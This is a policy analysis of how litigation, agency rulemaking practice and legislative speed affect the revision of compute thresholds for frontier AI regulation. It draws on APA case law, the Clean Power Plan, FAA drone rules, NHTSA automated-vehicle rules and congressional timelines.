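| Universal injunction | Before or after | The agency cannot enforce the new threshold against anyone |
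| Vacatur | After ruling against the agency | The new threshold loses its legal effect, and the old one usually returns |
| Remand without vacatur | After ruling against the agency | The new threshold stays in force while the agency corrects its mistake |

To win a stay or a preliminary injunction, a challenger generally has to show that it will probably win the case and that, in the meantime, it will suffer harm a later victory cannot repair. The court also weighs the harm to others and the public interest. A developer could argue that it would never recover its compliance costs from the government or the months it lost while officials tested its model. The government would point to the harm an untested model could cause.

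Courts choose remand without vacatur mainly when the agency can probably fix its mistake and removing the rule would be disruptive. An agency can therefore lose a case and still have its threshold take effect on time.

### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

In June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted universal injunctions in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about birthright citizenship. Six justices held that the Judiciary Act of 1789 does not let judges issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. The majority expressly left open the question of stays and vacatur under the APA, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) explains. Dlugoleski (2026) notes that no justice mentioned section 705, which does not specify the scope of a stay.

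The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases with universal injunctions in the five months before *CASA* and 16 in the year after. Most of the later cases concerned executive orders, funding and other policies, but in one the court blocked a regulation on personal financial data. The decision matters little for an AI threshold so far, because challengers can still ask for a stay or vacatur, and several lower courts have refused to apply *CASA* to those remedies.

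The Supreme Court may soon restrict vacatur too. In August 2026 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the universal vacatur of two parts of a rule on surprise medical bills and reversed it for a third, according to Mealey's *En Banc 5th Circuit Nixes Part Of Agencies' No Surprises Act Rule* (2026). In October the government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows universal vacatur at all, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate a 76% chance that the Court will take the case.

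The government argues that "set aside" in section 706 does not create a remedy, and that section 703 limits courts to traditional remedies such as injunctions. Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* reports that Justice Kavanaugh has rejected this reading. The law professor Ilan Wurman offers some historical support for the government. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wurman on "Set Aside"* (2026), one of the two 1938 laws that first used "set aside" for regulations let courts set a regulation aside only as it applied to the person who sued.

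The law professor Aditya Bamzai told Reuters that if the government wins, agencies could keep enforcing unlawful rules against everyone except the plaintiffs, potentially for years, as reported in Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026). That would protect a rule covering thousands of companies much better than an AI threshold, because only a few companies train frontier models and all of them can afford to sue. A limit on vacatur would do more to protect a rule that *raised* the threshold. The likely challenger would be a safety group or a state, which the rule does not regulate, so an order that covered only the challenger would be useless.

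### Grounds for striking down a threshold

A court can reject a threshold because the agency explained it badly. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Transportation Department had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the belts would work. The Supreme Court ruled against the department for failing to explain why it had not required airbags alone. An AI agency that lowered its threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 would have to explain why it had not chosen 3 × 10^25. It would also have to justify raising the threshold, since *State Farm* concerned a repeal.

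*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) made agency rules harder to defend in court. The EPA had imposed pollution controls on 23 states, and courts had already suspended its plan for 12 of them. The other states argued that the agency had not explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective for a smaller group, and the Supreme Court agreed. In *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, Revesz (2025) contends that the EPA had given such an explanation and the Court dismissed it. Revesz ran OIRA from 2023 to 2025 and is not a neutral observer, but four justices also dissented. An AI agency would be wise to explain in advance why its threshold would still make sense if a court exempted some developers or struck down one of the duties attached to it.

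A court can also find that the agency lacked authority. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites a 2010 Energy Department rule that defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's figure. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended this deference, so a court would now decide for itself which definition fits the statute better.

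The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims an "unheralded power" that would transform its authority. The Court blocked OSHA's vaccine standard on similar grounds. However, Bloomberg Law's *Major Questions' Losing Record Since West Va. v. EPA* (2024) found that challengers often raised the doctrine but lost more cases than they won.

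Congress can remove most of this risk by writing into law that a named agency "shall set and update" the number of training operations above which a model counts as a frontier model. The agency would then be using a power that Congress plainly gave it. A statute with some guidance on how to choose the number should be safe for now, because the Supreme Court declined in 2025 to revive the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over.

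Courts can reject a rule even when Congress has explicitly authorized the agency to write it. In the surprise billing case, Congress had authorized three departments to set the method for calculating a benchmark price, the median of insurers' contracted rates for a service "that is provided by a provider". The departments told insurers to include rates from contracts with doctors who never performed the service. In *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that this contradicted the statute. The departments had issued the rule without prior comment, and when they said they could not tell who provided which service, the court replied that they could have asked. An AI agency with power over "the number of training operations" would face a similar problem if it quietly started counting inference.

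Challenges can also come late. The general time limit for suing over a federal rule is six years, and courts used to count from the rule's publication. In *Corner Post* (2024), a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees, and the Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the rule first injures the challenger. A company that first crosses an AI threshold in 2032 could challenge a threshold set in 2027. Late challenges are a small problem for a threshold that changes often, but they could threaten the definitions and counting methods that stay the same from one revision to the next. Congress can set a shorter limit, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which generally allows 60 days.

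### The Clean Power Plan

The Clean Power Plan shows how much a stay can matter. The Obama administration published it in October 2015 to cut carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. The plan let utilities meet their targets by shifting generation to cleaner sources instead of fitting expensive controls to the dirtiest plants (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2022). Coal companies and several states sued.

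The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the EPA's Clean Power Plan in January 2016. On 9 February the Supreme Court suspended it by five votes to four, without giving reasons and before any court had ruled on whether it was legal. The D.C. Circuit heard the case that September but never decided it. A new administration took office, asked the court to wait, and repealed the plan in 2019. A court set the repeal aside in 2021, but the plan did not come back into force. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the EPA had lacked the authority to issue the plan.

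The plan never bound any power plant. The industry still met the plan's 2030 emissions target about a decade early, largely because gas and renewable energy became cheap. An AI regulator cannot count on similar luck, since market pressure pushes developers towards more capable models.

The EPA also lost in the Supreme Court over its 2012 limits on mercury from power plants, but no court suspended those limits. By the time the Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that the agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate, most plants had already complied or were about to. The D.C. Circuit then left the limits in place while the EPA corrected its analysis. Whether a court grants a stay can matter more to the revision delay than who wins the case.

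### How often rules end up in court

Challengers sued over 26% of EPA rules, and 35% of its significant ones, according to a count by Coglianese that Johnson cites in *Ossification's demise*. *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (Wagner) found an even lower rate for the EPA's 90 rules on toxic air pollution, only 8% of which reached a judgment on appeal. For decades, scholars and officials repeated that challengers took 80% of EPA rules to court, a figure that *Litigating EPA Rules* (Coglianese and Walters, 2020) traces to a hunch by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency.

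But the folklore is about right for the EPA's biggest rules. Johnson found that challengers sued over more than 75% of the economically significant rules the agency issued from 2001 to 2005. Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto's *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts* found a rate of 76% for the EPA's major rules from 1996 to the end of Donald Trump's first term. Across all agencies, challengers sued over only 397 of 1,870 major rules, about 21%. The health department's rate was 18%, perhaps because many of its major rules set payments instead of imposing costs.

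A lower AI threshold would be more like an EPA rule than a Medicare payment update, because it would put new duties on a few rich companies, each with a lot to gain by blocking it. Few people would have both a reason and a legal right to challenge a higher threshold.

Agencies do worse in court than they used to. Of the 320 challenged major rules that received at least one judicial opinion, 49% survived intact. The rate fell from 63% for rules from the Clinton administration to 31% for rules from Trump's first term. *Biden Rules Through 2023* (Institute for Policy Integrity, 2024) gives a preliminary rate of 41% for Biden's rules. Some rules that did not survive intact still stayed in force. EPA rules survived intact 36% of the time, but the agency's success rate rises to 62% if mixed results that left the rule in force count as wins.

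Challengers also increasingly choose their court. Over half of the challenges to Clinton's major rules began in the D.C. Circuit, compared with 12% of those to Trump's. Nearly 38% of the initial filings against Biden's rules were in the Fifth Circuit or its trial courts. Lawsuits against the same rule in several courts have become more common too. They make a stay more likely, because any one court can suspend the rule for everyone if it does not limit the stay to the plaintiffs. If three courts each had an independent 20% chance of granting a stay, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Congress can prevent this by sending every challenge to a single court.

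Cases often last for years. The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's 2024 soot limit more than two years after the agency issued it. The doctors in the surprise billing case sued in November 2022 (Mejdrich, 2026, *Full 5th Circ. Invalidates Part Of No Surprises Act Rules*), and four years later the parties were still arguing about the remedy.

### The expected delay

A rough formula combines these risks:

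*E* = *c* × (*s* × *L* + *v* × *R*)

Here *E* is the expected delay and *c* is the chance that somebody sues. If somebody does sue, *s* is the chance that a court suspends the rule for the length of the case, *L*, and *v* is the chance that the court finally vacates the rule. *R* is the time the agency needs to replace it.

Suppose that a case lasts 24 months and that a replacement takes 12, the median for notice and comment.

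| Revision | Chance of a suit | Chance of a stay | Chance of vacatur | Expected delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raising the threshold | 20% | 10% | 30% | 1.2 months |
| Lowering it with explicit authority | 75% | 20% | 30% | 6.3 months |
| Lowering it with doubtful authority | 75% | 50% | 60% | 14.4 months |

The chances of a suit come from the rates at which all major rules, and the EPA's major rules, were challenged. The 30% chance of vacatur roughly matches the EPA's loss rate on reviewed rules (38% on the generous count) multiplied by the share of challenged rules across all agencies that reached an opinion (about four in five). The chances of a stay and the 60% chance of vacatur are guesses. The last row is probably too low, because an agency that lacks authority cannot simply issue the rule again and may have to wait for Congress.

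Explicit authority cuts the expected delay from lowering the threshold by more than half, to 6.3 months. That average is misleading, however, because hardly any revision would be delayed by about that long. If courts eventually vacate every rule they suspend, litigation would cause no delay in 77.5% of cases. In another 7.5%, the agency would lose without a stay and need 12 months to replace the rule. In the remaining 15%, the old threshold would stay in force for the full 36 months.

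Long delays also do disproportionate damage when capability grows exponentially. At METR's recent rate, task horizons would triple in 6.3 months but grow 512-fold in 36 months. Average growth across all cases is about 78-fold, nearly all of it from the 15% of cases with a three-year delay. Legislators should therefore worry less about the typical lawsuit than about the 15% chance of a long stay.

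### Companies also sue over statutes

Supporters of delegation can reply that a threshold set by Congress would end up in court too. Drug companies, for instance, challenged the law that lets Medicare negotiate prices, arguing that it violated the separation of powers, due process and the ban on excessive fines. Law360's *5th Circ. Upholds Drug Negotiations In Blow To Big Pharma* reports that the Fifth Circuit rejected those claims. Technology companies have also fought state laws for years. Two of their trade groups sued in 2024 over a Texas law on children's use of online services. In October 2026 the full Fifth Circuit threw out a July ruling by three of its judges and agreed to rehear the case, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026).

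The reply is only partly convincing. Most constitutional objections to an AI law would concern the duty it imposes, not the compute threshold that triggers it. A developer that thinks the government violates free speech by making it publish a safety plan can argue this whether Congress or an agency chose 10^26, so that risk is much the same either way. But a court can also strike down an agency's rule because the agency gave poor reasons or exceeded its authority, and neither objection works against an act of Congress.

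*CASA* widens the gap between agency rules and statutes by limiting injunctions. Challengers to a federal statute have to rely mainly on injunctions because Section 705 stays and vacatur apply only to agency action. Unless the Court also restricts vacatur, a single judge can block an agency's new threshold for everyone more easily than a threshold that Congress amended.

### Delay before anyone sues

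Challenge rates do not measure the time agencies spend trying to avoid a lawsuit or prepare for one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that agencies may regulate more cautiously because they can no longer rely on *Chevron*. An agency might also weaken a threshold to satisfy a developer that threatens to sue, and a count of lawsuits would not include that concession.

Revesz describes how agencies protected their rules late in the Biden administration. In response to *Ohio v. EPA*, they explained at greater length why parts of a rule could survive if a court struck down the rest. They listed earlier rules that had used similar powers, to show that the new one was not "unheralded". They also tried to finish important rules earlier in the President's last year, so that the next Congress could not easily overturn them.

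Preparing rules for litigation takes time, but it probably also helps them survive. Coglianese and Walters credit the EPA's staff with learning to manage the risk of litigation, and found that challenges and losses stayed within a fairly narrow range over fifty years. If such precautions added six months to drafting every AI threshold, that would roughly equal the 6.3 months of expected litigation delay. The agency would recover that time only if the precautions prevented most of the stays and losses that would otherwise occur.

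Much of the burden will probably come with the first rule, because an agency that later revises it can reuse the explanation and evidence for a method that a court has upheld, as long as the method still tracks the risk.

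## Drones and automated vehicles

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) have taken years to write general safety rules for drones and driverless cars, and court challenges explain little of the delay. Both agencies started with rules written for machines with a person at the controls. They have acted within weeks or months when they dealt with one company at a time or only demanded information.

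### Small drones and the missed deadlines

In February 2012, Congress told the FAA to issue a rule on small drones (those under 55 pounds) by August 2014 and to safely integrate civilian drones into the national airspace by the end of September 2015.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2012 | Congress sets the 2014 and 2015 deadlines |
| September 2014 | FAA starts granting exemptions to commercial operators |
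| February 2015 | FAA proposes the small-drone rule |
| December 2015 | Interim registration rule takes effect |
| June 2016 | FAA publishes the small-drone rule, Part 107 |
| May 2017 | Court strikes down registration for hobbyists |
| December 2017 | Congress restores registration |
| December 2019 | FAA proposes remote identification |
| January 2021 | FAA publishes the remote identification rule |
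| March 2022 | Advisory committee reports on flights beyond the operator's sight |
| March 2024 | FAA begins full enforcement of remote identification |
| August 2025 | FAA proposes Part 108, on flights beyond the operator's sight |
| July 2026 | FAA sends the final Part 108 rule to the White House |
| December 2026 | FAA misses the deadline for publishing it |

The older rules fitted drones badly. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) explains that a 1968 rule requiring pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft was written for pilots looking out from on board. Anyone paid to fly a drone also needed a commercial pilot's license, which takes 250 hours of flight time, mostly spent learning things of no use to a drone operator.

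By December 2014 the FAA had completed nine of the 17 drone tasks in the 2012 Act, most of them late, according to a Transportation Department auditor's testimony, *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hampton, 2014). It had not yet proposed the small-drone rule, which it had once planned to propose in June 2011, before Congress set any deadline. Some of the delay was technical, because there was no mature system for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. But a special advisory committee had also worked on performance standards for more than nine years without reaching agreement, and the White House budget office made the FAA substantially rewrite its five-year plan.

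The FAA missed the 2015 deadline too, and a spokesperson said final rules should be ready "late next spring", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The delayed flight of the news drones*. The agency nearly met that forecast, publishing the final rule in June 2016. It had proposed the rule in February 2015 and received more than 4,600 comments. Those 16 months were not much longer than the 12-month median for all agencies, but the FAA had been trying to accommodate small drones since 2008, so it took far longer to propose the rule than to finish it.

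The FAA's small drone rule, Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016, two years after the statutory deadline. It let people fly small drones commercially by day, within sight and generally below 400 feet, after passing a knowledge test. Because drones were changing quickly, the agency also gave itself the power to waive many of these limits for operators who could show that a flight would be safe.

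### Thousands of exemptions

Section 333 of the 2012 Act let the government approve low-risk commercial drones without waiting for the rule. The FAA began granting exemptions under it in September 2014 and by early December had approved seven of 159 requests. All seven came from film companies.

The FAA's early reviews of drone requests took up to 215 days. In 2015 the agency began using contractors and a template for requests that resembled ones it had already granted. Monthly approvals rose from 34 in March to 314 in May, and the total passed 5,500 by the summer of 2016, according to an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016).

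The FAA saved time partly by checking less. It relied on what applicants wrote and did not verify that they met the conditions. The auditors found operators flying without the required pilot's license. The agency recorded only a mailing address for each operator, often that of a lawyer's office. One FAA office received reports that an operator was regularly flying at night, against the terms of its exemption, but passed them on only four months later, when an inspector asked.

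An AI regulator could grant exemptions from a testing duty just as quickly if it accepted developers' descriptions of their models without checking them. A false description of a small drone that stays away from people and airports can do only limited damage, but a developer that understates its model's capabilities could cause far more harm.

In March 2016, the FAA also raised the altitude limit for most exempted flights from 200 feet to 400 by amending a blanket authorization, without a rulemaking. This is about the closest parallel in the drone record to a quick change in a compute threshold. However, it loosened a limit and applied only to operators who already depended on the FAA's permission to fly.

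### The registration rule

The FAA's fastest binding rule made owners register their drones. On 19 October 2015, the agency announced that the law requiring aircraft registration covered drones, and it asked the public how registration should work. A task force made recommendations. On 16 December, the agency published an interim final rule, which took effect on 21 December, 63 days after the announcement.

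Owners had to register online for $5 and mark each drone with a number. People who already flew model aircraft had until 19 February 2016 to register. Those who refused could face fines and up to three years in prison.

The FAA claimed good cause to skip the usual comment period for its 2015 rule, *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft*. The rule cites an estimate that Americans would buy 1.6 million model drones that year, about half of them in the last quarter. Many buyers would know nothing about aviation. Reports of potentially unsafe flights had risen from 238 in all of 2014 to 1,133 in the first 11 months of 2015, and drones had grounded aircraft that were fighting wildfires in California. The existing paper registry could not have handled the new owners.

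The FAA's own figures weakened its case for an emergency. The agency wrote that reports had "escalated at an increasing rate" over several months, but they peaked at 193 in August and fell to 96 in November. That was still almost three times as many as the previous November, and many more drones were plainly about to be given as Christmas presents. Even so, a challenger could have argued that the FAA had watched the problem grow all year and had time for an ordinary rule.

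No court decided that question. John Taylor, a hobbyist who represented himself, made the simpler objection that Section 336 of the 2012 Act barred the FAA from promulgating "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA replied that it was only starting to enforce an older statute. Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) rejected this argument because the agency had created a new registration process, new fees and new penalties for people who had never had to deal with it before. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. He accepted that registration might well improve safety, but held that this could not override the text.

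The court vacated the rule only for model aircraft on 19 May 2017, so owners of commercial drones still had to register. That August, the court refused to hold the FAA in contempt for continuing to apply the rule to hobbyists outside section 336's protection, such as those who did not follow a community organization's safety guidelines.

Congress reinstated the rule less than seven months later. A clause in the annual defense authorization act, which became law in December 2017, identified the vacated rules by docket number and ordered that they "shall be restored to effect", as quoted by Rupprecht Law. The next year Congress repealed section 336.

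The episode is evidence both for and against the agility claim. The FAA went from announcement to binding rule in nine weeks. Without a stay, the rule bound hobbyists for 17 months, a period that included the rush of sales that had worried the agency. But Congress fixed the defect in less time than the median agency takes to finish a rule after proposing it. Congress had unusual advantages: the text already existed, the FAA had the system running, and the clause could be added to a large bill that Congress passes every year. For a new AI threshold, it would have none of these advantages except perhaps the annual bill.

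The FAA could not have fixed the rule itself, however quickly it acted, because Congress had taken away the power it needed. A Commerce official who lowered a threshold under the FRONTIER Act would also lack the power to do so, because the Act allows only increases. The lower threshold would not survive a court challenge, even with strong evidence of danger.

The FAA used good cause for drones again in February 2019, when it issued an interim rule that moved the registration number to the outside of the aircraft. According to the FAA, police and security agencies feared that a first responder who opened a compartment to look for the number might set off a hidden explosive. This narrow change dealt with a specific danger, and it fits the case law on good cause better than the first rule did.

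### Four years to remote identification

A drone with remote identification broadcasts its identity, its location and its operator's location. The FAA proposed requiring this on 31 December 2019 and published the final rule 12 and a half months later, on 15 January 2021. That interval is almost exactly the median.

The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) took much longer to put into practice. It gave manufacturers until September 2022 and operators until September 2023 to comply. To keep up with changing technology, the rule sets out what a drone's identification broadcast must achieve and lets anyone propose a technical method. But manufacturers couldn't use a method until the FAA had accepted it. The FAA was late in accepting the main industry standard, so just before manufacturers had to comply, it announced that it might not penalize companies that missed the deadline.

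A year later, the FAA also delayed enforcement against operators, by six months to 16 March 2024. According to its *Enforcement Policy Regarding Operator Compliance Deadline for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2023), about 590,000 commercial and recreational operators lacked the equipment, and add-on broadcast modules were expensive and hard to find. Hobbyists could fly without the equipment at approved sites, but the FAA had approved only 412 applications for these sites and had not yet reviewed another 1,206. The FAA (2024) warned that after the delay ended, violators could face fines or lose their pilot certificates.

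Full enforcement therefore began more than four years after the proposal, and notice and comment took only a quarter of that time. A revised compute threshold would need no new hardware, and developers already know roughly how much computation they use. But if developers who crossed the threshold had to pass a government-approved test, they could be stuck waiting for the test in the same way.

After the comment period, the FAA dropped one contested proposal, which would have required drones to also send their data over the internet to private service companies. The final rule requires only the broadcast. In the same document, the FAA revised and adopted parts of its 2015 registration rule, which had been interim for five years.

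### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 requires operators to keep drones in view, which rules out most deliveries and long pipeline inspections. In March 2022 an FAA advisory committee recommended rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA proposed such rules in August 2025. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, it had started work on them more than four years earlier.

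In May 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to publish a proposed rule and 16 months after that to finalize it. In June 2025, Donald Trump ordered the agency to issue the final rule by 1 February 2026. The FAA published the proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months late, and then missed the February deadline as well (DroneXL, 2026).

DroneXL attributes the delay in the FAA's Part 108 drone rule to a dispute over safety rather than slow bureaucracy. Currently, small drones must give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposed rule, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. Many small planes would need new equipment to keep the right of way. The FAA reopened the comment period twice, and in January 2026 it asked specifically about this provision. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan,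 2026) reports that GAO later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions.

*Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the final rule reached OIRA on 10 July. It was still there when Congress's deadline passed on 7 December, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The review had by then lasted about five months, well over the usual 90-day limit. The President had personally set a deadline for this mostly permissive rule, but his support evidently did not settle the remaining disagreements.

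Operators can still fly while the general rule is unfinished, but CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most flights beyond the pilot's line of sight need an individual waiver from Part 107. The waivers have made the delay bearable for companies that can get one, and may have reduced the pressure to finish the rule.

### Cars without drivers

The FAA forbids commercial drone flights unless a rule, exemption or waiver allows them. NHTSA, by contrast, lets car manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and sell them without prior approval. A driverless car that still has a steering wheel and pedals can meet those standards, so the states largely decide whether it may carry passengers.

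| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | House passes an automated-vehicle bill, which dies in the Senate |
| May 2019 | NHTSA asks for comments on standards that assume a driver |
| February 2020 | First exemption for a driverless vehicle |
| March 2020 | NHTSA proposes changes to occupant protection standards |
| June 2021 | NHTSA orders companies to report crashes |
| March 2022 | NHTSA issues the final occupant protection rule |
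| April 2025 | New framework widens exemptions and loosens crash reporting |
| September 2025 | NHTSA announces three more rulemakings |

The vehicle safety standards are an obstacle for companies that want to remove the driver's controls. One standard requires a foot-operated brake. The occupant protection rule dealt with an easier part of the problem, but still took two years to finalize after it was proposed. It settled how crash standards apply to the front left seat when there is no steering wheel in front of it, and it exempted delivery vehicles that never carry people.

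NHTSA has taken longer to address harder questions. In September 2025 it announced rulemakings for vehicles without manual controls, covering gear selection, windshield wiping and defrosting, and lighting. It planned to publish the proposals in spring 2026, about seven years after it first asked for comments on such standards.

Orders have been much quicker than rules. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than 100 named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, using its existing power to investigate defects. The order took effect within weeks and required companies to report serious crashes within a day. NHTSA amended it that August, again in 2023 and again in 2025, when it gave companies five days instead of one and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes. No rule in either agency's record changed so often. However, the order collects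 information and does not set a standard for how safely a car must drive.

Recalls can be quick too, because a company can fix its cars with a software update. In December 2023 two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by mid-January and filed the recall with NHTSA in February. It did most of this itself and had a commercial reason to hurry. A recall of an AI model that anyone can download would be much less effective, since the developer cannot update other people's copies.

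Exemptions have a mixed record. Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, applied in October 2018 and got the first one in February 2020. General Motors applied in January 2018 and withdrew its application in 2020 before receiving a decision. The 2025 framework allowed vehicles built in the United States to qualify for a separate demonstration exemption, and Amazon's Zoox received one that August for a vehicle with no manual controls.

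By statute, a company with an ordinary exemption of the kind Nuro received can sell at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA can process applications faster, but only Congress can raise the limit. The House voted in 2017 to raise it in stages to 100,000. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, but the full Senate never voted on it, and Congress has not passed an automated-vehicle statute since. Congress was slower here than NHTSA, itself a slow agency, even though it had a specific replacement figure and strong industry support.

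Driverless service still grew. Waymo passed 250,000 paid rides a week in spring 2025 using ordinary cars with steering wheels, which needed neither the exemption nor the statute.

### How well the comparison fits AI

These agencies had advantages that a new AI regulator would lack. The FAA already had authority over aircraft, including drones, and NHTSA could order crash reports without new authority from Congress. Both had experienced staff, though not necessarily with the relevant expertise. In April 2016, with thousands of drone operators already approved, FAA inspectors had only two online courses on drones, both out of date. A new AI regulator would have to build its expertise from scratch and compete with AI developers for experts.

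Drones and automated vehicles also developed more slowly than frontier AI. In 2015 the FAA expected model drone sales to grow by 23% a year, a rate that would double them in a little over three years. The AI task horizons METR measures have recently doubled every four months. Sales don't measure capability, though, and unsafe drone flights rose nearly as steeply during 2015 as anything in AI. But the central technical obstacle, getting a drone to avoid other aircraft by itself, stayed much the same for years, so the FAA lost less by waiting than an AI regulator would.

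Other differences favor the AI regulator. The FAA and NHTSA mostly wrote new systems of rules, while a threshold revision may change one figure. The FAA also had to consider hundreds of thousands of drone operators and the pilots who share the sky with them, whereas a compute threshold affects a few dozen companies at most. The time taken by Part 108 therefore does not imply that an agency needs four or five years to lower a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

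The kinds of action that were quick for drones and automated vehicles should also be quick for AI. Exemptions, waivers and the higher altitude limit all relaxed restrictions, so the companies affected had no reason to resist. The registration rule and the crash-reporting order added duties for many people at once, but both mainly required information. Neither agency quickly imposed a new general limit on what companies could build or operate. An AI threshold that determines who files reports might therefore be set as quickly as the crash-reporting order if Congress provides the authority. A threshold that determines which models must pass a test before release looks more like the general standards that took years.

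The harm from the delay also depends on what the law allows in the meantime. Under the FAA's system, a late rule mostly hurt businesses that wanted to fly drones, and they lobbied Congress for deadlines. But developers of an AI model below an outdated threshold can release it without the duties the threshold triggers. They lose nothing while the agency deliberates, and the people exposed to the risk may not know there is a rule to push for.

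## How fast legislatures amend statutes

A slow agency may still be faster than a legislature, so the comparison also depends on how long legislatures take to change a number they have already enacted. Congress usually takes years, though it has passed major laws within days. State legislatures have been much quicker on frontier AI; New York, for example, rewrote its law in 80 days.

### Where a federal bill can stop

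After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees, and most bills go no further. A committee that takes up a bill debates amendments and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide whether it gets a vote. In the Senate, a minority can keep debate going unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. If the second chamber changes the text, both chambers have to agree on one version. The President can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

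The Senate can skip most of its steps by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this. Every unfinished bill expires when a Congress ends after two years, and its sponsors have to start again.

Members introduced about 16,000 bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, and 274 became law, fewer than one in 50. That rate overstates how often Congress blocks legislation, because many bills are duplicates or were never meant to pass, and text from failed bills often becomes law inside larger ones. A short bill that changed one number at an agency's request would have better odds than most. But it would still need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, while an agency can change a number by rule without either.

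Counting from a bill's introduction to its signature makes Congress look faster than it is, because no bill can last longer than two years. For example, in June 2016 Congress overhauled the core provisions of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, 13 months after a House member introduced the successful bill. But Senator Frank Lautenberg had introduced his first reform bill in 2005, and the law had been failing for much longer. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the "least burdensome" way to control the risk, as the statute required. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under the same section before Congress removed the requirement, 25 years after the ruling. Congress had delegated these decisions to the EPA, but the agency still had to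 wait for Congress to fix the statute.

### Laws passed in days

Congress can also be faster than any ordinary rulemaking.

| Law | Count starts at | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---:|
| CARES Act (pandemic relief) | Senate bill, 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 |
| Bank rescue | Treasury proposal, 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
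| TikTok divestment law | House bill, 5 March 2024 | 24 April 2024 | 50 |
| Chemicals overhaul | House bill, 26 May 2015 | 22 June 2016 | 393 |

The first four all took less time than the 74-day minimum for notice and comment. In each case, leaders of both parties wanted a law and agreed on roughly what it should do. A law that passes quickly can still be slow to take effect. The TikTok law gave the app's Chinese owner 270 days to sell, and when the time ran out, Donald Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement.

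The annual defense authorization bill is a more regular opportunity. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members attach unrelated provisions to it because it is almost certain to become law. Past bills included the repair of the drone registration rule and the 1997 limit on computer exports. The bill can also respond to recent events. According to Lau and colleagues, members were pushing for stricter chip controls in that year's bill within about a month of the October 2026 New York Times report about a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

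A provision left out of the defense bill waits another year. At the recent rate measured by METR, AI task horizons grow eightfold in that time. If an updated AI threshold has an even chance of getting into each year's bill, it has a one in eight chance of missing three in a row. Task horizons would grow 64-fold between the first miss and the third.

### Congress and frontier AI in 2026

Congress started quickly on frontier AI in 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the sponsors wanted comments before introducing a bill. The draft put its main safety duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also have barred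 states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, a provision that safety groups immediately opposed.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. They had replaced the $500 million test with tests that also count development spending. Changing a threshold is easy while a bill is a draft, because the members drafting it only have to agree among themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and as of early September no further action had been recorded.

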